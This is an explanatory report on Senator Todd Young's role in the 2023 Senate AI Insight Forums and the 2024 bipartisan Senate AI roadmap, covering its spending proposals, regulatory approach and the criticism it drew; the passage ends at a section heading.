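# Senator Todd Young and the 2024 Senate Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy

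## Todd Young and the AI Insight Forums of 2023

Todd Young is a Republican senator from Indiana. In May 2023 he joined three colleagues in what became the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group: the Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and the Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota. That autumn the four hosted nine closed meetings with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums. On 15 May 2024 they published a 31-page report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the roadmap. It advises the Senate's committees and has no legal force.

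Young graduated from the Naval Academy, served in the Marine Corps and entered the House of Representatives in 2011 before moving to the Senate. He sits on the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, according to *Senator Todd Young*, a biography from NTI, a security non-profit on whose board he has an honorary seat. His first AI bill came long before ChatGPT. Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* (2017) lists him as a sponsor of the FUTURE of AI Act, with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey.

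The three senators tried again in 2020. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee* (2020), their bill would have created an advisory committee of companies, unions, universities and civil liberties groups. Its members would have had 18 months to send Congress recommendations on jobs, privacy, competitiveness, bias and the use of AI in policing. The Commerce Committee approved the bill on 22 July 2020, the last step listed in ProPublica's *S.3771* (2020). The bill would have had experts study AI but would not have regulated it. Young was still recommending roughly this kind of study four years later.

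### The chips bill and Schumer's choice

In Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad* (2024), a week before the roadmap came out, Schumer gave his own account of how he and Young came to work together. He was on an exercise bike in the Senate gym when Young suggested that they do something together to bring chip manufacturing back and fund research. After several drafts and name changes, the result was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Schumer said this was "our model" for the AI effort.

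Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reports that Young had been the chief Republican negotiator on the chips bill. A trade association official who followed those talks called his place in the AI group "sort of a logical extension", and Young spoke of the "connective tissue" he already had with Schumer and with technology executives. The four senators had agreed to work together before 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress under oath to regulate AI, and they met in Schumer's office the next day.

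Schumer seems to have wanted Young more as a proven partner than as an AI specialist. The specialists were Heinrich, an engineer who co-founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, and Rounds, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, mistakenly called Young co-chair of the caucus. *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, from Heinrich's office, lists Heinrich and Rounds as the chairs and Young as an ordinary member.

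The CHIPS and Science Act also explains much of how Young thinks about public money. In federal spending, an authorization permits a programme and usually names a sum that Congress may spend on it, but the money itself comes from an appropriation, normally in a separate law. The chips half of the Act provided money, which Young put at $53 billion, for semiconductor research and for incentives to build factories in the United States. The science half grew out of the Endless Frontier Act, an earlier bill by Young and Schumer. It mostly authorized spending on research through bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, without appropriating the money.

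Young thought this left "half of that hard work" done, since Congress could now appropriate money for AI research if someone persuaded its members. Persuading them proved difficult. In a July 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)* (2024), he said that support for the research money had mostly split by party, with Democrats in favour and only a handful of Republicans, himself included, speaking up for it. He told colleagues worried about the deficit to look at the ratio of debt to GDP, and argued that research raises GDP. This argument works only if the research increases GDP by a larger percentage than it increases the debt. Young called the return "off the charts" but gave no number. Congress had still not provided the money the following winter, when *Todd Young's AI Playbook* (Strain, 2025) described an essay in which Young again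 urged it to fund the science half in full.

Young joined the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress and the president on biotechnology and defence, in March 2022 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young Named to National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, 2022). He now chairs the commission, but he did not during the forums. It announced his selection as chair on 12 September 2024, four months after the roadmap (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, 2024).

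### How the forums worked

A Senate bill ordinarily goes to the committee that covers its subject. The committee may hold public hearings, at which witnesses read statements and senators question them in turns of about five minutes. Its members then amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate, where a contested bill generally needs 60 of the 100 votes to advance. If the Senate passes the bill, it goes to the House and then to the president. The FUTURE of AI Act of 2020 got as far as the committee vote.

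Schumer thought hearings would be too slow and too shallow for AI. In a speech hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 21 June 2023, he said that senators taking five-minute turns would not arrive at the right policies, and that AI would have changed by the time they acted (CSIS, 2023). Young made the milder complaint that members seldom get deep into a subject in a hearing of two or three hours. Under both men's approach, the committees would still write the bills, and the forums would inform them. The committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI, by Schumer's count in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Senate's First AI Insight Forum*.

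First came three closed briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. One of them was the first classified briefing for all senators devoted to AI alone, as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, note. The nine forums ran from September to December. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, kept lists of who came, from which these totals follow:

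| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Overview | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
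| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

That makes 165 seats, the same figure that Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, gives, and 163 people, since two guests came twice.

At the first and most famous forum, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman sat at the same table as union and civil rights leaders. More than 65 senators came to listen but could not ask questions. Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. This was a weak consensus, because "a role" could mean almost anything. Attendance then dropped. About 20 senators and 60 staff came to at least part of the second forum, according to VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts for the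 eighth forum, on catastrophic risk.

The later sessions were shorter and looser. Schumer moderated and opened the eighth by giving each guest thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. The hosts seem to have been asking many questions by then. Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators' questions were strong and well informed, and that he saw around 80 staff taking notes.

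The mix of guests varied a lot between forums. Around 60% of those at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Civil society had a smaller share at the national security forum, where the 21 guests included two civil liberties groups and one union. From the start, critics objected to the corporate presence and to holding the forums behind closed doors.

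Young liked holding the forums behind closed doors. He told an audience at Notre Dame in April 2024 that there was less pandering and less "showboating" without cameras, according to *‘Rapid advancements in every realm’* (2024) in The Observer, the student newspaper. At an Axios event on 28 November 2023, he said he was "a little surprised" by how little senators had disagreed, including over how far to protect workers from the technology, according to The Hill's *Young says labor issues could lead to bipartisan disagreements on AI regulation* (2023). He expected more disagreement once the committees took over and the cameras returned, and he thought it might be over labour questions.

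Miller judged that the next day's forum proved Young right, because the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right in a person's voice and likeness while the film studios withheld support from the bill that would create one. That seems generous to Young, whose prediction was about the parties. The dispute shows that labour questions were contentious, but it was between forum guests, and two Democrats and two Republicans backed the draft bill.

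### Young's case for light regulation

Young explained his views on AI to many audiences between August 2023 and April 2024, and his core argument hardly changed. He gave the longest version in a conversation hosted by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI and so has a financial interest in how the government regulates it. *American Dynamism Summit* (a16z, 2024) dates the conversation to 30 January 2024. The interviewer, a16z partner Martin Casado, had been a guest at the eighth forum, and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had been a guest at the second. Casado's questions were friendly. The transcript appeared on 5 March as *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024).

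Young's argument starts from the claim that most of what people fear from AI is already illegal. "Many of these laws we have merely need to be applied," he said on a POLITICO podcast, as quoted in the law firm Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023). He gave invasion of privacy and racial discrimination in banking as examples in an October 2023 interview with Roll Call, *'You want your senators to read books'*.

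The banking example is a good one. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision, although a victim may find it harder to prove why a model rejected them. Privacy is a weaker example, because the United States has no general federal privacy law, and the guests at the sixth forum largely agreed that AI legislation would have to include privacy rules. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a different kind of gap at the fourth forum. He told Miller that some products, such as software that screens job candidates by analysing video of them, may not work for anybody. A tool that fails everyone equally does not discriminate, so discrimination law would not obviously cover it.

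Young accepted that there were gaps and wanted Congress to find and fill them one use at a time. "We want to focus on use case and assess the need to regulate accordingly," he told CNBC the morning after the first forum, according to his office's *Young Joins CNBC's Squawk Box to Discuss AI Insight Forum* (2023). Under this approach, a diagnostic tool and a chatbot would face different rules even if both used the same model.

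Young thought the rules should usually be "technology-agnostic", meaning that the law forbids a harmful act whatever tool a person uses to commit it. He told a16z that American law has mostly worked this way, and he credited this approach with helping to keep the country's technology businesses dynamic. It also means that government neither favours nor holds back particular technologies. He suspected some colleagues of wanting to use the AI debate to pass bills they had drafted two decades earlier. Technology-agnostic laws also have the practical advantage of not needing to define AI. Young did not draw this connection, but he admitted at Notre Dame that senators had no agreed working definitions of AI.

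Young opposed a new AI agency, but he wanted the government to have more expertise in applying existing laws to AI. In September 2023 he told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) that short-term consultations with outside experts would be a more agile way to build it. By January 2024 he also wanted permanent AI expertise in the White House and specialists inside every agency, who could spot problems in their own field and draft new regulations where necessary. This would require substantial hiring, and if agencies cannot do it, they will struggle to apply the existing laws that are said to cover most of the risk.

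Young wanted to keep new rules light partly because of China. He wanted the United States to lead "so that our values are embedded in this technology", rather than those of the Chinese Communist Party. He thought that if American companies built the leading systems, and the United States and its allies agreed on technical standards for privacy and consumer protection, other countries would end up using technology that reflected those standards. His other reason was that overregulation could prevent useful advances. He asked the Notre Dame audience to imagine that new treatments for cancer or Alzheimer's disease never arrived because Congress had overregulated. Legislators can easily overlook such losses because voters do not see the drugs that were never developed.

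Young wanted the government to regulate AI with restraint but spend heavily on research. At the same event, he defended the chip subsidies against free-market critics at the *Wall Street Journal* and the American Enterprise Institute: "The market has failed, there's no substitute for a semiconductor."

He also wanted both open models, which anyone can run and modify, and closed ones, which companies keep to themselves. He said on CNBC that open models "democratize" AI. Because someone might misuse them, he wanted American companies to stay far enough ahead to "counter any bad effects" of the next wave. That would work only if the defence was ready before the attack, and he did not claim it always would be. When Casado asked whether catastrophe was more likely with AI or without it, he said he expected "some unsteadiness" in the short run, while people worked out countermeasures, and lower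 risk in the long run.

### Pathogens and the order of study and restriction

When Young described technology-neutral law, he nearly always said "typically" or "for the most part", and he allowed for exceptions in rare cases where there was a compelling argument. The danger he raised most often was biological. He told Roll Call that AI combined with DNA synthesizers, which make genetic material to order, could help "bad actors" produce germs that might kill millions or billions of people. "That is a genuine risk," he said, denying that he was being sensationalist. He told Bloomberg Government that it was one of the scariest things he had learned and "the very reason" for putting a smart regulatory structure around AI.

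Existing law is least helpful here. Mass murder is already illegal, but prosecution after a pandemic comes too late to prevent the harm, so a useful rule has to cover the tools, or access to them, beforehand. Young compared the task with reducing the risks of nuclear technology a generation ago. The comparison is odd for someone with his preferences, because the United States controls civilian nuclear technology through a dedicated agency and a good deal of technology-specific law.

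At the end of the a16z conversation, Casado asked Young for his own p(doom), which Casado said Young had asked him at the forum. "Low, but not non-existent," Young answered. He said such scenarios were unlikely but would be very harmful, so the country should hedge against them, starting by studying them much better. He thought restrictions that would delay the benefits of AI should wait until "we really know what we're talking about".

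Taking the easier steps before the harder ones is sensible, and it is hard to object to the studying, but study takes time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat in the same forum as Casado, rejected the request for a probability. He told Miller that doom is "a decision problem", since people's choices will determine the outcome. In his view, people may be sceptical of the risk if they already know how to control such systems, but nobody in the room had said that they did. Schumer argued for the forums on the grounds that AI moves too fast for ordinary hearings. If so, it may also move too fast for a long period of study. Young's sense of urgency wavered. In October 2023 he saw a recognition that "we're going to have to act pretty soon", but in January 2024 he described his approach as "sort of a wait-and-see".

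By April 2024, Young had joined Cantwell and two other senators in introducing the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would put some of what he had studied into law. The bill would authorize the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, the US standards agency, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*. While talking about superbugs at Notre Dame, Young said the institute's job was to develop standards for AI. Congress would have to approve the money in a separate vote, as with the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act.

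## What the roadmap proposed on spending and regulation

The roadmap came out less than four weeks after Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. Unlike that bill, which Congress could have passed into law, the roadmap was only advice. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group presented it as a set of "areas of consensus" for committees to take up before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, or afterwards. Schumer said at the launch that the group meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees (Ambrose, 2024, *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) thought there might not be time for one comprehensive AI bill, but reported that the senators hoped committees would use the roadmap to draft bipartisan bills.

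The recommendations fill 16 of the 31 pages, under eight headings that follow the subjects of the forums. Most of the other pages list the guests and summarise what they said.

The roadmap is not binding, but its verbs indicate how firmly the senators back each proposal. "Supports" is the strongest, and all four senators use it to say that Congress should pass a comprehensive federal privacy law. They use "encourages" for work they want others to do, such as committees writing legislation to strengthen the use of AI in American cyber operations. "Consider" leaves a committee free to do nothing. The roadmap uses it for a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens by their behaviour. "Explore" is weaker still, and the roadmap uses it to suggest that committees look into whether AI companies and the government need a centre for sharing information about risks.

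The senators often combined these verbs. On liability, they encouraged committees "to consider whether there is a need for" new standards, but did not propose any. Summaries often miss these differences. Miller and colleagues sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. They put both the privacy law and the social-scoring ban under legislation, although the senators had endorsed the privacy law and only suggested considering the ban.

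### Thirty-two billion dollars a year

The largest proposal was to raise spending on non-defence AI to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* notes that the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent commission led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission published its final report in 2021.

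NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) argued that universities were losing AI professors and graduate students to industry, that the country was training too few specialists, and that technical and ethical standards were falling behind the technology. The commission wanted Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion, up from about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* starts at $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and reaches the target in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The commission did not derive the target from a costed list of projects, and it described all its sums as initial estimates.

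By May 2024 the government was far behind this schedule. The figures for actual budgets come from NITRD, the federal programme that adds up what agencies spend on computing research:

| Fiscal year | NSCAI's proposal | Federal budget for non-defence AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.0 billion (enacted) |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (president's request) |
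| 2026 | $32 billion | no request yet |

The final figure for 2024 was slightly higher. NITRD (2026) put AI research at $3.9 billion across all agencies, or about $3.1 billion without the Defense Department's share. By either figure, the senators wanted to increase spending more than tenfold. The guests at the second forum had all agreed that the government should spend at least as much as NSCAI recommended, although several came from universities and companies that might expect to receive some of the money.

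Ordinary budgeting could not produce an increase of this size because Congress had capped spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, and extra money for AI within the caps would have had to come from some other programme. Congress can exceed the caps by designating money as emergency spending, and the working group encouraged the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency language that would fill the gap. Ambrose compares this with the emergency money for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act. Schumer was definite about using emergency spending but vague about how to secure it, saying, "We're going to figure out the best way to get it done."

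An emergency bill still has to pass both chambers and adds to the deficit. It is also poorly suited to a target of $32 billion a year, because emergency money usually comes in a single law, even if agencies spend it over several years. The senators left the yearly funding to the regular budget process and encouraged the White House and the appropriators to "continue assessing" how to meet the need.

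The roadmap listed many things to fund but gave no amount for any individual item. The list begins with a research effort across the main science agencies, covering the use of AI in fields such as biotechnology and ways to make AI more transparent, private and secure. It then names the unfunded accounts of the CHIPS and Science Act, research on advanced AI chips, a shared computing resource for researchers, prize competitions called AI Grand Challenges, and AI testing at NIST, including the AI Safety Institute. It also includes repairs to NIST's buildings, new computer systems for the bureau that enforces export controls, election-security grants for local governments, and better IT across the federal government.

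I would not call all of this AI research, and nor did the senators.

The roadmap proposed $32 billion for "AI innovation", whereas NSCAI had proposed that amount for AI research and development. If building repairs and election grants counted towards the target, Congress could have reached it while funding less new research than NSCAI wanted. The working group adopted NSCAI's figure but not its proposed National Technology Foundation, a new agency for turning research into usable technology, with a budget rising to $20 billion a year.

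Defence spending would have been additional. The senators listed twelve priorities, including tools for evaluating models at the nuclear weapons agency, defences against AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, trustworthy software for autonomous military platforms, and more supercomputing inside the Defense Department. They gave no total for defence, but Schumer told reporters it would be "probably about as large as the non-defense", which would bring the total to around $64 billion a year. NSCAI had recommended $8 billion a year for the Defense Department's AI research. Schumer may have been counting more than research, but he did not explain the difference.

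### Existing law, privacy and liability

On regulation, the senators started with existing law, as Young usually did. They wrote that consumer protection and civil rights law must "consistently and effectively apply" to AI systems and to the people who build and use them. They also warned that using "black boxes", AI systems whose results nobody can readily explain, may be unacceptable where the law requires an explanation. American lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision, which is hard to do if the lender cannot interpret its own model.

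Committees were therefore to look for gaps in the law in their own fields and make sure that regulators could get the information they needed. "If necessary", they could add case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, such as testing or transparency. This is close to the use-by-use approach Young had described on CNBC. In *The Road to Regulating AI*, Frazier (2024) points out that the meaning of "high-impact" use is unclear, and infers that it covers areas such as health care and criminal justice. A committee could claim to be following the roadmap whether it wanted many new rules or hardly any.

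The senators were firmer about privacy, where they wanted a "strong comprehensive" federal law covering how much data companies collect, how they secure it, what rights consumers have over it, when companies need consent, and what data brokers may do. But they avoided the two questions that had done most to block earlier privacy bills: whether federal law should override state privacy laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it. The roadmap also contains nothing on whether Congress should override state AI laws, which later became a major dispute.

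The roadmap left open who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that one company built on another's model, and the tool misses a cancer. The patient might have a claim against the hospital, the toolmaker or the model's developer, and the more the system does by itself, the harder it is to decide who was at fault. The senators acknowledged this difficulty and asked committees to consider whether the existing standards needed clarifying or adding to. Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier she would have liked more on the liability of developers whose models have certain biological capabilities. She thought uncertainty about this might be holding back innovation, and that Congress could protect responsible developers with safe harbours.

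### Rules based on what a system can do

The working group had heard several ideas about which AI systems the rules for the most serious risks should cover. One was to use technical measurements, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did this, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold is easy to check but is a rough guide to danger, because a small, efficient model may be able to do more harm than a large one. Another idea was to classify systems by use, which works well for software that screens job applicants but less well for general-purpose models, because they have no single use.

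The senators preferred a "capabilities-based" regime, in which the rules depend on what a system can do. A model that could substantially help someone make a pathogen would face stricter rules, regardless of its size or intended purpose. Hopkins welcomed this approach for biological risks because it would leave most work on AI and biotechnology unaffected.

The drawback is that somebody has to measure the capability, and a test may miss an ability that users later discover. Researchers also have to keep devising new tests as models improve. The senators accepted this and wanted committees to support better testing methods, update the rules as the research advanced, and explore "proxy metrics" where tests could not yet measure a capability directly. Computing power is an obvious proxy, so a threshold like Biden's could have returned as a temporary measure.

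This part of the roadmap is less consistent with Young's preference for technology-agnostic rules written separately for each use. A capabilities-based regime applies to AI systems themselves, possibly before anyone has used them. It does fit the exception he made for biological weapons.

The senators asked committees to develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant" requiring developers to test their models before release, but did not say that testing should be required. They took a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. They asked committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and develop a policy based on the answers.

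The national security section contains the most drastic possibilities. Committees were to work out "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and whether security mechanisms built into advanced chips were feasible. They were also to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, perhaps on the model of Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons design. Such information is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Applied to AI, the same principle could make a company's own model a state secret as soon as training finished.

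### A developer about to release a model

The roadmap encourages companies to test their models in detail and not to release a system that "cannot meet industry standards", but it does not name any standards. If a company had finished training a powerful model in June 2024 and its own tests suggested that the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, the company could largely have decided for itself whether it had met the standards.

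The roadmap would not require the company to tell the government what it had found, although Biden's order might if the model was large enough. The company would not need a licence or an outside evaluation. It could publish the model for anyone to download, since the senators only asked committees to investigate how open and closed releases differ. If somebody later used the model to cause an outbreak, courts would have to apply existing liability law.

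Suppose the committees had followed every recommendation and chosen the strictest version each time. The company would have to submit the model for testing before release. Export controls might stop it from selling access abroad, and if the model was dangerous enough, the government might classify it and prevent any release. Both outcomes are consistent with the roadmap, because the four senators agreed on the questions for committees to answer but left most of the answers open.

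The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have let developers such as this company volunteer their models for testing in a programme run by NIST and the Department of Energy. The programme would have given priority to security risks, including biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, and could have used classified facilities. But the company would not have had to disclose anything, and NIST would have gained no new enforcement powers. If the tests had confirmed the danger, the government could have warned the company and perhaps published its findings, but it could not have used the bill to stop the release.

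### Young's bills and what he said at the launch

The roadmap overlaps with the Future of AI Innovation Act. It proposes funding the AI Safety Institute, which the bill would authorize, and cites the bill's section on grand challenges by number. Two other passages nearly repeat the bill's wording. One is about a laboratory where NIST and the Department of Energy would use AI to "identify, test, and synthesize new materials". The other is about a report from the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, on federal laws that affect AI innovation and the ability of "companies of all sizes" to compete. Somebody evidently worked from the bill, though not necessarily Young. Cantwell was its lead sponsor, and according to the Senate Commerce Committee, some provisions came from recommendations by the National AI Advisory Committee, which grew out of an earlier bill by Cantwell and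 Young.

The CREATE AI Act was Heinrich's bill, with Young and Rounds among its co-sponsors. It would establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in law, giving researchers outside the big technology companies access to computing power, data, training and places to test AI systems. The National Science Foundation was already running a pilot with supercomputers and AI models from government and industry, but supporters wanted a law to make it permanent and fund it fully, according to FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*. The roadmap endorsed passing the bill and then funding the resource.

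The roadmap's passage on the CHIPS and Science Act most closely matches what Young had been asking for. It lists the accounts that Congress had authorized but not fully funded, including the National Science Foundation's technology directorate, regional technology hubs and computing research at the national laboratories. Schumer, who had written the original bill with Young, shared this priority too.

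The senators asked committees to consider the recommendations of the biotechnology commission on which Young sat, particularly those on keeping adversaries from acquiring what they would need to develop a bioweapon with the help of AI. They also wanted money for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens. A smaller proposal was a public campaign to teach Americans about the benefits and risks of AI and how to recognise it. Young and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced a bill for such a campaign that summer.

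Young had wanted AI specialists in every agency, but the roadmap noted only that existing recruitment programmes offered opportunities to hire them. It did not propose a new AI agency, which Young opposed.

At the launch, Young talked mostly about American leadership and China. "We lead the way right now," he said, according to Indiana Public Media's *Young, others seek to combat China’s influence in AI policy roadmap*. He argued that giving developers and users a general direction and "regulatory certainty" would help unlock AI's potential. He also argued again for standards shared with allies, this time adding openness and transparency.

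The text gives little support to the claim about certainty. Developers could learn from the roadmap that Congress might one day require tests before release, restrict exports or change liability rules, but not whether it would do any of these. "General direction" was a fairer description. In a written statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*, Young called the recommendations the "most comprehensive and impactful" bipartisan recommendations on AI that Congress had ever issued. They were broad, but they could not yet have had much impact on the day they were published.

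Any new law would also have to pass the House, where Republicans held the majority. Young said he had been in touch with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's AI task force, and had found him encouraging. Young expected House members to receive the roadmap very well.

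## Criticism of the roadmap and the replies to it

The roadmap pleased technology companies and disappointed most of the civil society groups that responded to it. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected twenty statements, most of them critical. The critics usually addressed Schumer, who as majority leader decided which bills reached the Senate floor. They seldom mentioned Young, but several of their objections apply to positions he held.

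### Closed doors and delay

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies, called the forums a "stalling tactic". They argued that Congress already had plenty of evidence and proposals, and that the forums diverted the momentum for regulation into private meetings dominated by industry. Meanwhile, the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 to 460 in a year, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). If AI Now is right, companies could avoid regulation without having to defeat a bill, as long as the talks continued until the election.

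The forums took time, but it is less clear that they stopped any legislation. The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out. Two of the bills got no Republican votes, according to an Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2024), because Republicans thought they would usurp the states' authority and might violate free speech. Cancelling the forums would not have removed those objections. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI expert who attended the first forum and thought the roadmap was weak, also doubted that the four senators could have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

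Young's own remarks are some of the best evidence for AI Now's charge. In January 2024 he told a16z that the forums had helped to "keep certain colleagues honest" who might have been ready to "move forward aggressively" with regulation. He added that the hosts had spent at least half the time on the benefits of AI, and perhaps should have spent more. He evidently valued the forums partly because they restrained colleagues who wanted to regulate more, though this does not amount to stalling, since he did want some bills to pass.

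The claim that industry dominated the meetings is harder to assess. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a coalition's reply to the roadmap, gives the technology industry's share of participants across all nine forums as 41%. Miller's count for the first six was 44 of 108, also 41%, so the coalition may have applied a partial count to the whole series. The guest list that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group printed in the roadmap's appendix shows how much the balance varied between forums. Five union officials and four company representatives attended the workforce forum, whereas nine of the 21 guests at the national security forum came from companies, including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI.

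Some of the complaints do not match the list of forum participants. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said that Clearview AI, Microsoft and Amazon got far more air time than human rights groups. Microsoft sent five executives to four forums, but nobody from Amazon appears on the list. The coalition wrote that the national security forum had no critics of the technology used to police migrants. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) attended that forum, and in its response to the roadmap it objected to AI systems that contribute to searches of travellers at the border. Still, a head count is a poor measure of influence, and Elon Musk probably influenced the discussion more than most guests did.

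Young defended the closed doors by saying they made people more candid. He told The Hill that once the cameras were on, constituents would expect senators to fight for their side. This is plausible, but it does not explain why only the four hosts could ask questions, a rule that MeriTalk describes. The discussion also remains private, although the guests' written statements are public. The hosts could have kept cameras out and published a transcript later, but some guests might then have been more guarded. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to both the closed doors and the limit on questions at the time, accusing "tech billionaires" of wanting to lobby Congress in private "with no questions asked".

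### Civil rights and present harms

Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had also attended the first forum. She told Roll Call that AI systems could cause people to lose housing, jobs or access to education, even when the developers could not fully explain the decision. The ACLU gave the example of tenant-screening software, which may attach an eviction or criminal record to the wrong person because the names are similar. The ACLU said that such errors harm Black and Latino applicants most.

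The ACLU wanted Congress to reinforce existing civil rights law with new protections. People would receive notice when AI played a part in a decision about them and could use a human alternative. Companies would have to audit their systems and withdraw any discriminatory ones they could not fix.

The ACLU's position challenges Young's view that most existing laws "merely need to be applied". A tenant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to sue, however clear the law is. The roadmap partly addresses this concern, because the senators wanted regulators to have the information they need to enforce the law, but they left notice, testing and human review for committees to consider.

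Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, both guests at the second forum, had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding White House principles from 2022. The Blueprint covers safety, discrimination, privacy, notice and access to a human decision-maker. Nelson said the roadmap had been "whittled down by compromise" before anyone had written a bill, and that it was stripped of protections for fundamental rights. Her claim about rights is too strong, since all five of the Blueprint's subjects appear in the roadmap. But privacy is the only one on which the senators clearly backed a comprehensive new law.

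Venkatasubramanian complained that the senators had ignored the executive branch's progress. They did mention "many AI initiatives" already under way in the federal government, but they named neither the Blueprint nor Biden's executive order.

Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that the word "bias" appears only three times, twice in the appendix. His count is right if "biased" is included, since the main text has "bias" once and the appendix has "biased" twice. The coalition also quotes him as counting 28 uses of "innovation", but around ten of those are in names, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows. Counting words also misses the senators' proposals that address bias without using the term, such as legislation to ensure that financial companies use "accurate and representative data" in their models.

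The roadmap's one sentence containing "bias" is stronger evidence for Overton's criticism than his count is. In it, the senators acknowledge that "some have concerns" about harmful bias, although their own summary of the fourth forum says guests told them that the effects of AI in areas such as housing and health care were "happening now".

Chowdhury noticed that the senators had not dealt with AI in criminal justice. The subject appears only in the appendix, in a list of topics discussed at the fourth forum. The main text proposes expanding law enforcement's use of data analytics against drug trafficking but makes no proposal on wrongful suspicion or arrest.

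The coalition published its reply, a "shadow report", on 20 May 2024. Thirteen organisations contributed, including AI Now, Accountable Tech, Color Of Change and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. EPIC (2024) counts 53 organisations and individuals as contributors or signatories. They considered it futile to analyse the roadmap in depth and instead collected 206 sources under eleven headings as evidence that Congress could already act.

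They wanted enforceable laws that would make companies validate and test their AI systems, limit the data they collect, and give workers a say in how employers use AI. They also wanted to protect immigrants from AI surveillance, strengthen enforcement of competition law, and stop AI from worsening climate change. These are aims rather than draft bills, but Congress could have found draft text in the model Online Civil Rights Act from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The act would ban algorithmic discrimination and require tests for bias before and after a system goes into use.

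The coalition exaggerated when it wrote that the senators had failed to commit to any regulatory guardrails, because they had supported a privacy law that would address data minimisation, one of the coalition's own demands. Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had attended the sixth forum, called the roadmap an important step and also supported many of the shadow report's goals.

### Who would benefit from the money

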